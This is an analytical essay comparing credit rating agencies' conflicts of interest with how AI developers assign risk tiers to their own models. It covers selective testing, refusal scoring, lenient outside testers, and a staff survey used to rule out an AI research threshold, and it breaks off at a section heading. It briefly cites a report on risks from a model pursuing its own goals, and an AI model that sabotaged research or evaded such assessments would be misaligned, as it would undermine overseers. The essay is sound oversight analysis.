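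Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied these departures in 916 CDOs, using data from one large agency that they don't name. Their 2009 working paper gives the following averages for deals issued between 1997 and 2007:

| CDOs | AAA share under the model | AAA share issued | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% | +12.1 points |
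| Fifth with the smallest share under the model | 42.6% | 69.4% | +26.8 points |
| Fifth with the largest share under the model | about 85% | 85.3% | about 0 |

Most of the adjustments (84%) increased the size of the AAA tranche. They also narrowed the gap between the top and bottom fifths of deals, from about 43 points under the model to 16 in the deals that reached investors. A buyer who looked at the size of the AAA tranche would therefore have thought the deals much more alike than the agency's own model implied.

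Discretion can be legitimate, since a simulation omits some relevant factors. But Griffin and Tang found that the factors the agencies say they consider, including the manager's experience, insurance and extra collateral, explained very little of the adjustments. Extra collateral should justify a larger AAA tranche, yet it was associated with a smaller adjustment.

Noise in the model could explain the large upward adjustments at the bottom without any bias, but not why the agency left the highest results about where they were. If the model was noisy, its lowest results would often have been too low and its highest too high, and a sensible analyst would have pulled both towards the average. The adjustments also did badly as forecasts. If they had contained good information, the deals with the largest adjustments should have held up better than the model implied. Instead, those deals suffered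 more downgrades by July 2009. An adjustment ten points larger was associated with odds of a more severe downgrade that were about 21% to 38% higher, depending on which other factors Griffin and Tang controlled for.

Apart from the adjustments, Griffin and Tang found that until about April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the agency's published default standard for AA. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard, the tranches it rated AAA would have averaged BBB.

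None of this proves that fees caused the adjustments, because the data include no comparable agency that charged investors. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* gives better evidence of a motive. It reports that agencies adjusted upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, as they might if they feared losing the deal.

### When a fee outweighs a reputation

Credit rating agencies often argue that inflating ratings would be foolish, because nobody pays a rater that nobody believes. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) shows when that argument holds.

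In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability d. The agency announces its fee, F, and receives a private signal about the investment that is correct with probability q. The agency then proposes a good or bad rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns the fee only for a good one.

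Suppose the signal is bad and the agency proposes a good rating anyway. It collects F. The investment really is bad with probability q, and then defaults with probability d. If it defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it R, the value of its future business. The expected cost of lying is therefore q × d × R, and the agency inflates when

F > q × d × R.

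If the agency's signal is right 90% of the time, a bad investment defaults 20% of the time and the agency's future business is worth 40, then the expected cost of lying is 0.9 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.2, so the agency would lie for a fee of 8 but not for a fee of 5.

The fee an agency can charge for an inflated rating rises with the share of investors who are trusting. These investors take the rating at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on how the bonds perform. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's position, so an inflated rating adds nothing for them, and the issuer will pay only for the extra sales to trusting investors.

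Booms make rating inflation more attractive by changing both sides of the inequality. Investors check less, which raises F, and fewer bad investments fail, which lowers d. If d falls from 20% to 10% in the example, the expected cost of lying drops to 3.6, and an agency that was honest at a fee of 5 now inflates, even though its staff, methods and reputation at stake are the same. A large or repeat issuer also makes inflation more attractive, because more of the agency's income depends on keeping it happy. A better signal can encourage or discourage inflation, because it makes a good rating worth more to the people who trust it but also makes a lie easier to expose.

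In their model, Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, though they acknowledge that this is difficult in practice. If investors catch only half of the lies, the expected cost of lying also halves, so the deterrent is probably weaker than the formula implies.

### Stricter grades from the same paying clients

Company ratings became stricter in the decades after rating agencies switched to charging issuers, which suggests that issuer fees don't reliably produce inflation. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014), in *Have rating agencies become more conservative?*, found that ratings for companies with the same characteristics fell by an average of three notches (the small steps between grades) between 1985 and 2009. A company rated AAA in 1985 would have been rated AA− by 2009, and one rated BBB in 1985 would have lost its investment-grade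 status twenty years later.

One check was to model how S&P had graded companies from 1985 to 1996, apply that model to companies from 1997 to 2009, and compare the results with the grades S&P actually gave. The actual grades were lower than the model predicted. Greater risk in corporate debt does not justify the difference, because defaults within each rating category fell over the period. London Business School's *Have credit rating agencies become too lenient?* reports that lenders charged the companies most affected by the stricter standards less than their grades implied. This suggests that lenders thought the new grades too harsh, which is a reason to doubt that S&P was correcting earlier generosity.

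These companies were paying for their ratings throughout. The reputation model can explain part of the contrast with CDOs. Bolton and colleagues cite US regulators' finding that 11 arrangers accounted for 92% of CDOs backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), so losing one client could cost an agency a lot of business. Company bonds come from many separate issuers and have long default records, so a lenient grade is easier to expose. This explains why agencies might keep rating companies honestly, but not why they would keep getting stricter. Baghai and colleagues concede that the existing theory of inflated structured products doesn't explain the tightening either.

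Another challenge is that S&P kept its subprime ratings too high even after the fees disappeared, according to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023), which looked at July 2007 to June 2009. Banks had issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 but issued almost none after the end of 2007, so S&P had no new subprime business to win by being generous. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS correctly forecast that 257 bonds in a set of 480 would lose all their principal. At the time, S&P rated 39 of those 257 bonds investment grade and put only 36 in CC, the grade for bonds that are almost certain to default.

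Lucas blames incompetence, arguing that the issuer-pays model had let S&P make money for decades without being good at credit analysis, so it lacked the skill when it finally needed it. The benchmark forecasts come from UBS research that Lucas identifies as Lucas's own work, which would be a problem if events hadn't borne them out.

The test isn't clean, though, because S&P assigned the original grades when there were plenty of fees to earn. The episode therefore concerns a rater's willingness to correct old ratings, and S&P had other reasons to be slow. With each downgrade it admitted a mistake, possibly to people considering a lawsuit, and the banks that arranged mortgage deals had other business to offer. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also found that the best contract for encouraging an accurate first rating can leave an agency slow to admit its errors. Lucas does establish the narrower and more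 useful point that removing a bad incentive doesn't create the ability to rate well.

The most direct defence of issuer-pays is by Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a report for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Mandel argues that issuer-pays lets the agencies publish their ratings free to everyone, which exposes them to daily scrutiny. Agencies also know that investigators will go through their files after the next crisis. Under investor-pays, Mandel expects harsh grades when a fund is buying and slow downgrades once it owns the bonds, so one conflict would give way to two. As evidence that the ratings carried a signal even in the worst markets, Mandel reports what had happened by 2016 to securities that Moody's and S&P rated in 2006:

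| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage-backed securities that defaulted | CDOs that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Prime (the top group) | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

The ratings are in the right order in both columns, so an investor who used them only to choose between two mortgage bonds would have done better than by guessing. But they badly understated the risk of default on mortgage securities. S&P describes AAA as able to withstand a downturn like the Great Depression, yet more than a fifth of the top group of these securities defaulted. Mandel thinks we can reasonably expect agencies to judge only relative risk within a sector. That may be fair to the agencies, but judging relative risk isn't enough for AI tiers, because a developer can rank its models perfectly and still place all of them one tier too low.

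### What a favourable tier saves

A favourable tier lets an AI developer avoid the consequences of a worse one. Karnofsky gives the most detailed account of the resulting pressure. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy and led the rewrite that the company published in February 2026.

Under the old policy, the next thresholds for weapons and automated research called for security that could stop theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models heavily enough to have a similar effect. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, so Karnofsky felt pressure to find that the models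 lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky felt similar pressure to conclude that the company's protections were on track to be strong enough, but did not think the company's judgments had been unreasonable.

Both halves of this testimony suited Karnofsky. He was defending a decision to drop the old commitments, and distorted judgement was one of the arguments for dropping them. As an Anthropic employee, he also has an obvious reason to say that the calls were sound. I still give the first half more weight, because companies seldom volunteer that their risk assessments were under pressure, and because the account explains how the pressure arose. The second half is one insider's opinion of colleagues' judgement, and someone under pressure may not notice every effect it has.

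Karnofsky also complained that a pause by one company would do the public little good if its rivals carried on. In the earlier example, escalation cost 1, the harm was 20 and the developer bore a quarter of it, so the cut-offs were 5% for society and 20% for the developer. If rivals' models mean that escalation prevents only a quarter of the harm, the cut-offs rise to 20% and 80%. The public then has less reason to want the pause, and the range in which the developer's interest differs from the public's grows from 15 percentage points to 60.

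Williams and Freund accept much of this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, which could mislead people about the risk. They add that if Anthropic had kept its commitment to pause and relied on the escape clause for cases where competitors were less careful, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. On balance, they prefer an honest revision to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

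Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that set out the dangers its models pose and its reasons for going ahead. Karnofsky expects these to be more candid because a bad conclusion no longer forces a pause. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework". When a bad rating has weaker consequences, a company can give one more easily, but less happens when it does. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether anyone outside the company acts on the more candid reports.

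### Reasons to call a model dangerous

A developer may also gain from a worse tier, most obviously through publicity. When OpenAI announced that Astra could break into a widely used browser, it warned the public and also described a product that many security teams would like to have. A company that says its model is too powerful for ordinary release is also telling investors that it is ahead. It is hard to know how much this incentive matters, since a company that was simply telling the truth would make the same announcement.

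Karnofsky writes that the early safety policies were partly meant to try out practices that governments could later require, and Williams and Freund note that laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on those policies. A developer that wants stricter rules therefore also has a use for evidence that models are dangerous, particularly if the rules would bind its competitors too. But Karnofsky feared that a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

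Lawyers may favour caution too. If a model helps to cause a disaster, a document that placed it in a low-risk tier will be evidence in the lawsuit. According to Lucas, the US government sued the credit rating agency S&P in 2013 over its mortgage ratings, and S&P settled for about $1.5 billion two years later. Mandel points out, though, that the case produced no finding of fraud. A developer that moves its models to a higher tier too readily loses sales, but it is unlikely to face such a suit.

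Many of the people who rate the models took the job because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may read an ambiguous result as a dangerous one. They are also harder to overrule when they can point to a published commitment. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with getting busy departments to cooperate on protections that some would otherwise have put off, because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal.

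In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. In the meantime, the protections had required engineering work across many teams, and customers had complained that the filters blocked harmless requests. Anthropic's willingness to accept these burdens shows that it does not always choose the interpretation of the evidence that is easiest for it.

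The two sets of incentives matter at different tiers, so they don't simply cancel out. Suppose that publicity and the other private gains from escalation are worth 0.8 to the developer and nothing to society. With the same harm of 20 and the same quarter share, the developer's cut-off for a tier that costs 1 is now 4%, slightly below society's 5%, so the developer is a little too quick to escalate. If the cost rises to 5, as it might for a long pause, society's cut-off becomes 25% and the developer's becomes 84%, which makes the same developer very lenient.

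If that is right, developers should escalate fairly readily into tiers whose safeguards they already have or can soon build, and resist tiers whose safeguards are out of reach. Anthropic's experience fits this prediction, since Karnofsky describes the protections of 2025 as ambitious but achievable and says the pressure to deny capabilities arose at thresholds whose requirements the company couldn't meet. Astra's Critical rating fits too, since OpenAI was able to release the model two days later. But both cases could also be explained by a careful developer preparing early, so they are weak evidence for the prediction. A better test would be a model that clearly crossed a threshold before its developer had the safeguards ready.

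### How far the comparison with rating agencies carries

The credit evidence applies best when people with a stake in the result interpret inconclusive evidence. CDO analysts were allowed to depart from their model, and their clients preferred departures in one direction. A developer's committee has similar discretion, because it can weigh test scores as a whole, and it works for a company that wants to sell the product. It would be surprising if the committee were immune to the pressure that affected the analysts.

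Neither the fifth of a rating category that Jiang and colleagues found nor the 12 points that Griffin and Tang found is a sensible estimate for AI, partly because a developer saves costs instead of earning a fee. When an agency raises a bond's grade, the issuer saves on interest, while a developer keeps the whole benefit of a favourable tier, which suggests a stronger temptation. But a developer doesn't have to fear losing business to a more generous rater, and that fear seems to have driven some of the worst behaviour in the CDO market.

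Reputation also restrains AI developers less than credit rating agencies, because AI has no equivalent of a default record. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a default exposes the rating agency's lie. Suppose an AI model that a developer wrongly clears has a one in a thousand chance of causing severe harm that people can trace to it. Even if the developer's private evidence is right 90% of the time, fear of such harm would keep it honest only if its reputation were worth more than 1,100 times what it saves by clearing the model. Outside testers, leaked documents and employees who resign can expose a bad rating much sooner, so the real deterrent is stronger than in this example, but it depends on that exposure rather than on the harm itself.

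Unlike a rating agency, which doesn't have to own the bonds it rates, a developer uses its own models internally, often before anyone else does. It would be an early victim if one of them sabotaged its research or security. It would probably bear a much smaller share of the harm if a stranger built a weapon with its model's help. Self-interest should therefore make developers more careful about sabotage than about weapons. Anthropic's precaution of May 2025 was about weapons, so this kind of self-interest can't fully explain it.

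## How choosing among raters and tests biases the result

A published rating can be too favourable even when every rater is honest and careful, if someone with a stake in the rating chooses which result counts.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this argument about bonds in a 2009 paper, and explained it without the mathematics in an article for CEPR, a network of economists. In their model, each agency makes an honest estimate of a bond's quality, with errors that average out to zero. The issuer collects several estimates and publishes only the most favorable one, a practice known as rating shopping.

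Suppose a bond's true quality is 70 out of 100, and three agencies make independent estimates that are normally distributed around 70. The highest of the three will average 71.7 if the standard deviation is 2, and 78.5 if it is 10. On average, the highest of three estimates exceeds the true value by about 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest of five by 1.16. The bias from picking the highest estimate therefore grows with the number of raters and in direct proportion to how much they disagree.

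Skreta and Veldkamp used ratings shopping to explain why ratings went wrong so late. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet for decades upgrades were more common than downgrades. They argue that bonds became more complex. Agencies give a simple bond nearly identical ratings, and the issuer publishes all of them because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Once a bond is complex enough for the agencies to disagree, the issuer gains more by hiding the worse ratings. An issuer who shops for ratings also has a reason to make the next bond even more complex, to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

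Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many ratings the issuer had sought. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, they would subtract 8.5 points from the best of three ratings. But before the US financial reforms of 2010, a bank arranging a CDO could pay an agency a small fee to break the contract and keep its rating hidden, so investors couldn't tell whether a published rating was the only one or the best of several.

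### The same arithmetic for a risk tier

An AI developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous ability, so it is tempted to use the lowest result. Suppose a model's true ability is above a capability threshold by half a standard deviation of the test's noise. The model then has a 0.69 probability of scoring above the threshold on a single unbiased test. If the developer runs three independent tests and counts only the lowest score, that score is above the threshold only when all three are, which has a probability of 0.69³, or 0.33.

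| Result that counts | Chance of a flag, model half a standard deviation above | Chance of a flag, model half a standard deviation below |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Lowest of three | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Lowest of five | 0.16 | less than 0.01 |
| Highest of three (any flag counts) | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Average of three | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Treating a model as over the threshold when any of the three tests flags it catches nearly every model that is over, but it also flags two-thirds of the models that are equally far below. Averaging the three results classifies both kinds of model more accurately than a single test does, because it uses all the evidence and no one chooses which result to count.

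A developer can end up with the lowest of three results without meaning to. Suppose a team reruns a test whenever the score is alarming, in case something went wrong, and stops at the first reassuring score or after three attempts. Each rerun is reasonable, and the team may believe it is being careful. But it flags the dangerous model only 33% of the time, because all three scores have to be alarming. To avoid the bias, the team would have to rerun reassuring results just as often.

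The table assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, but refusals and bad prompting only lower a score, and little except having seen the answers in training makes a model look more able than it is. When poor elicitation is the main source of error, the highest score is usually the closest to the truth, and counting any flag produces fewer false alarms than the table implies. OpenAI's rule that a test result is a lower bound on ability therefore makes sense for this kind of error, but it would be too harsh for ordinary noise, such as luck on a short test.

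### When the tests share their errors

If three tests tend to be wrong in the same direction, their results differ less, and a developer gains less by choosing among them. The next table again uses three tests and the same two models, but the errors of any two tests can be correlated.

| Correlation between errors | Lowest counts, model above | Any flag counts, model above | Any flag counts, model below | Average counts, model above |
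|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

As the correlation rises, every rule gives results closer to those of a single test. Choosing the lowest result adds less bias, but the extra tests also add less information. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of three tests is barely better than one test.

Tests that share errors can bias the result even if nobody chooses among them. If all three tests use the same weak prompts, or the model refuses the same kind of question in each, all three scores will be too low. Neither averaging the scores nor treating a flag from any one test as enough will fix that. An outsider might take three reassuring results for three separate pieces of evidence when they amount to little more than one.

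For mortgage securities, a second or third credit rating offered little protection against a mistake the rating agencies shared. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the three big agencies' ratings of structured securities (those built from pools of loans). These correlations overstate how far the agencies shared errors, since any competent raters would agree that the safest securities are safer than the riskiest. But the paper also argues that a main cause of the collapse was the agencies' reliance on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together.

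### What happened to bonds with one rating

If issuers shop for ratings, a single rating on a security should be a bad sign, because other agencies may have offered lower ones. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 tranches bought as collateral by CDOs that were issued from 2005 to 2007. They compared each tranche's original rating with its rating in January 2008. Among tranches of the same type and year of issue, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Among tranches originally rated AAA, those with one rating were 13.8 points more likely to be downgraded.

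They also describe a plausible way for issuers to shop for ratings. S&P's model for CDOs backed by corporate debt made the generous assumption that companies in different industries were uncorrelated, and S&P had rated about 70% of the tranches in the sample that were rated by only one agency. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, 14 of which no other agency had rated.

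However, the result depends heavily on the statistical controls. The raw figures show the opposite pattern, with downgrades for 13% of the tranches with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that riskier or more complicated securities may have needed more ratings. If so, the controls are appropriate, but controlling for type and year may not fully account for differences in risk and complexity. In any case, only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating, so this kind of shopping can't explain most of the collapse.

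Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found the opposite pattern among 2,790 CDOs. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, even though investors had accepted lower interest in exchange for the second rating. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because only 35 of Benmelech and Dlugosz's single-rated tranches came from CDOs (most came from mortgage securities), and their data stop in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

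### Raters who move towards their rivals

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang think their result points to catering, in which an agency loosens its standards to keep a client. Catering biases the ratings themselves, whereas shopping biases only the selection among honest ratings. But agencies cater because issuers might shop, so an issuer may get a better rating without switching agencies.

To look for catering, the researchers collected the inputs that both agencies had used for 716 CDOs. The agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30% on average, and their default correlations by 57%. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through one model, the size of the AAA tranche differed by about a tenth. Yet in the wider sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% of these tranches by dollar value.

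The agencies narrowed the gap by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically went 7% above its own model. When S&P's assumptions about the collateral were more generous by the same amount, Moody's moved by 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but the banker arranging the deal could tell one agency what the other was prepared to offer. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he managed to refuse only one questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings.

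Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades, as in Griffin and Tang's earlier study, and the agency that had originally judged the collateral riskier later cut its rating further. Both findings count against the innocent explanation that each agency's analysts knew something their model left out, which the rival's assumptions happened to reflect.

Agreement between assessors of an AI model is weak evidence of accuracy if each knows what the other is about to conclude. Two firms that each report before seeing the other's result provide a much better check than two that agree on an answer with the developer present.

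### Does competition make ratings worse?

Competition gives issuers more raters to choose from, but it can also lower standards where issuers have no choice. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied ordinary corporate bonds in the years when Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its growth varied widely by industry. Between the two halves of the study period, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore test whether Moody's and S&P became more generous where Fitch's share grew most.

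Credit ratings rose slightly as Fitch's market share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share went with a rise of 0.19 of a notch in company ratings, equivalent to one company in five moving up a notch. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and the statistical evidence weakened. For individual bonds, the effect was about one in 17.

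A modest rise in the average rating can hide a serious decline in how well ratings separate risky companies from safe ones. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't suppress a bad grade. Becker and Milbourn think competition made the agencies care less about their reputations. In the reputation model from the previous section, a rater that expects to lose future business to a rival has less to lose from being caught. The finding is also compatible with the long tightening of company ratings described in that section. Becker and Milbourn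 compare industries within the same year, so standards could have tightened everywhere but tightened less where Fitch was growing. The finding is sensitive to how researchers control for differences between industries, so I put more weight on its direction than on its size.

Evidence from structured finance points the same way. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that agencies that entered the market after the financial crisis gave higher ratings than the established agencies. They also found signs that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share, at a time when the established agencies' reputations were already very poor and they had little extra fee income to gain from generosity. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that S&P eased its standards relative to other raters after a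 procedural mistake lost it much of its business in rating commercial mortgage securities. S&P then regained some of that business.

Competition among raters doesn't always make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which insurance company ratings became more informative after S&P began competing with a single incumbent, and other research in which competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors pay for stock analysts' work, if indirectly, and find out within months whether a forecast was right. An AI assessor that a developer chooses, and whose mistakes may never come to light, is much more like a bond rater than a stock analyst.

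### What an AI developer gets to choose

AI developers assign their own tiers, so they don't shop for them in the way that issuers shop for grades. But they can choose the evidence they base the tiers on. Some of these choices are documented, while others are only possible.

Developers are known to choose their outside testers, but there is no record of them misusing that choice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually give outsiders confidential access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A developer could use that power to drop a strict tester and rehire a lenient one, and a tester that wants to be invited back could soften its findings without being asked. In *Don't Let AI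 Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) predicts both outcomes if governments license private verifiers and let developers pick among them. The prediction is based on credit rating agencies, and the market for such verifiers barely exists yet.

Developers also choose the benchmark and sometimes change it. xAI switched to a modified version of MASK, which left outsiders unable to compare the new scores with the old limit. Nobody has shown that xAI changed the test to get a better score, and a developer can have good reasons to replace a flawed test. With little extra work, the developer can make the results comparable by running both versions once on the same model and publishing the two scores.

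Elicitation gives a developer even more room to bias the result, because it can get a lower score just by trying less hard to draw out the model's abilities. How the developer scores refusals can decide the result by itself. On the biology test, GPT-6 Astra crossed the threshold only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI published both scores rather than choosing the favorable one. A developer that published only the lower score would have misled its readers, even though the score was accurate.

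Leaving out results is another ordinary decision that can become selective. Google DeepMind (2026) says in its notes on the Gemini 3 Deep Think benchmarks that it left out a rival model's results on two science and mathematics olympiads because the model had returned empty answers, and another rival's results on a programming test because of repeated timeouts. It also took the earlier Gemini model's score on one exam from a public leaderboard but computed Deep Think's score itself. These comparisons were for customers and had no bearing on a risk tier, and the reasons look sound. Still, they show how many small decisions go into a table of scores, and readers can judge those decisions only because the company disclosed them.

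Safety tests seldom come with such a full account. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding. Suppressed results are therefore the hardest kind of selection to rule out. By the arithmetic above, they are also the most worrying kind, because a published score of "below threshold" is much weaker evidence if it was the most favorable of five attempts than if it was the only one. Setting an indicative threshold in advance doesn't solve this, since the developer can still choose the number of attempts. The developer would also have to commit in advance to the model version, the elicitation method and the number of runs, and then publish every run.

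### Which model did Google test?

A developer can also choose which version of a model to test and when. That was the issue in a dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model reasons longer about hard problems.

Google released an updated Deep Think on February 12, 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the company's existing flagship. Google's framework committed it to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher, of the Midas Project, reports that the group asked Google whether it had published new evaluations for the update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Those dated from the previous autumn, when Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). When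 the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had shown Deep Think to be safe to release.

A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). Gallagher inferred from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean that people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google's own publicity is stronger evidence for this than the timing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at the launch that, according to the company, the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had debuted in Deep Think the week before.

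That phrase is marketing and doesn't prove that the two products shared a model. Google might have developed a better reasoning method, applied it on top of Gemini 3 Pro for Deep Think, and then built it into 3.1 Pro. In that case, the spokesperson's first answer was accurate.

Even so, the first answer would be inadequate, because the commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on what an update can do, whether or not the underlying model is new. Raising a reasoning score from 31% to 85%, as this mode does, looks like a material increase in performance. Google could correctly reply that skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of skill at making weapons or breaking into computers, but a developer normally runs the tests to find out whether a model has those skills.

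The second answer is more relevant. If the additional evaluations covered the dangers in the framework, Google may have kept all its promises except to publish the results. If they were routine checks for offensive or harmful replies, it may have broken other promises too. Google's statement is compatible with both possibilities, and without published results nobody outside the company can tell which is right.

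The February release was a step back from Google's recent practice. When the company launched the previous generation of Deep Think in August 2025, it published a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). For Gemini 3 Pro, a review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, credited Google with releasing the model card and safety results together with the model, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5.

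Google released a much stronger system, initially justified the release with tests of an older model, and published no new risk evaluation at the time. There is no evidence that Google picked the older tests to avoid a bad result, or that Deep Think belonged in a higher-risk tier. But the practice would be dangerous even with good intentions. If the old version is half a standard deviation below a threshold and the new one is half a standard deviation above it, an unbiased test flags the new version 69% of the time and the old one only 31%. Repeating the test on the old version, however carefully, would not close that gap.

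## How developers decide a tier when tests no longer settle it

A developer's choice of tests can bias a result only while the tests still separate safe models from dangerous ones. Once the tests are saturated, the developer has to decide the tier another way, such as by surveying its staff, consulting experts, or building an argument from indirect evidence.

Such judgement can be better than a test score, because people who work with a model every day notice failings that a benchmark misses. But bias towards the favourable answer is harder to detect in judgement than in a score. Griffin and Tang could measure this bias in CDO ratings because the rating agency's own model gave them a baseline. A saturated test provides no baseline, and a developer makes only a few designations a year, which leaves little data for finding a pattern.

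Small biases can add up to a different rating. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gives a 20% chance that a model is over a threshold, but the developer leans slightly towards a favourable rating when it chooses whom to ask, words the question, handles odd answers and interprets the rule. If each of these four steps cuts the odds by a third, the estimated chance falls to 14%, then 10%, then 7% and finally 4.7%. This is below society's 5% cut-off from the earlier example, so the model gets a favourable rating. An outsider checking any single step would find little wrong, since reasonable people often disagree by more than the gap between 20% and 14%.

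### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses it when it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model stresses that this requires reliable work over long periods, so a model that can do most of the job's short tasks may still fall well below the threshold.

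Anthropic had built tests to rule the threshold out. A low score would show that a model fell short, while a high score would only call for a closer look. These are some of the results:

| Test | Mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190× at best, or 427× with an experimental setup |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Small research projects like Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.612 |
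| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex cases) | 90% | 66% |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |

Anthropic concluded that most of these tests could no longer help rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It had cautiously taken into account the scores of every version of the model it tested during training, which tilted the results towards finding the model dangerous. Its closer assessment then consisted mainly of a staff survey.

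The survey asked 16 technical employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been judging an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The published result was that 0 of 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

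Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would count against a rule-out. It says only that it would expect a model over the threshold to receive many of them, across most or all kinds of work. It did publish the original split of answers, which let outsiders question the final one. It also called the case for this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone".

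Anthropic had other evidence for the rule-out. It had found many real research tasks that the model failed but that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. Staff also said the model struggled to revise its plans and to keep track of large codebases.

The favourable designation saved Anthropic little. AI R&D-4 required two safeguards: a level of security that the company already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote that case anyway in a Sabotage Risk Report, which METR (2026) reviewed separately. It had promised such reports when it released its previous model, so that following its policy wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement. The security against state-backed thieves that Karnofsky thought out of reach was required only at the next threshold up. Saving money therefore doesn't obviously explain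 the weaknesses in the survey, which may have come from people designing the questions around the answer they expected.

### What METR found in the survey

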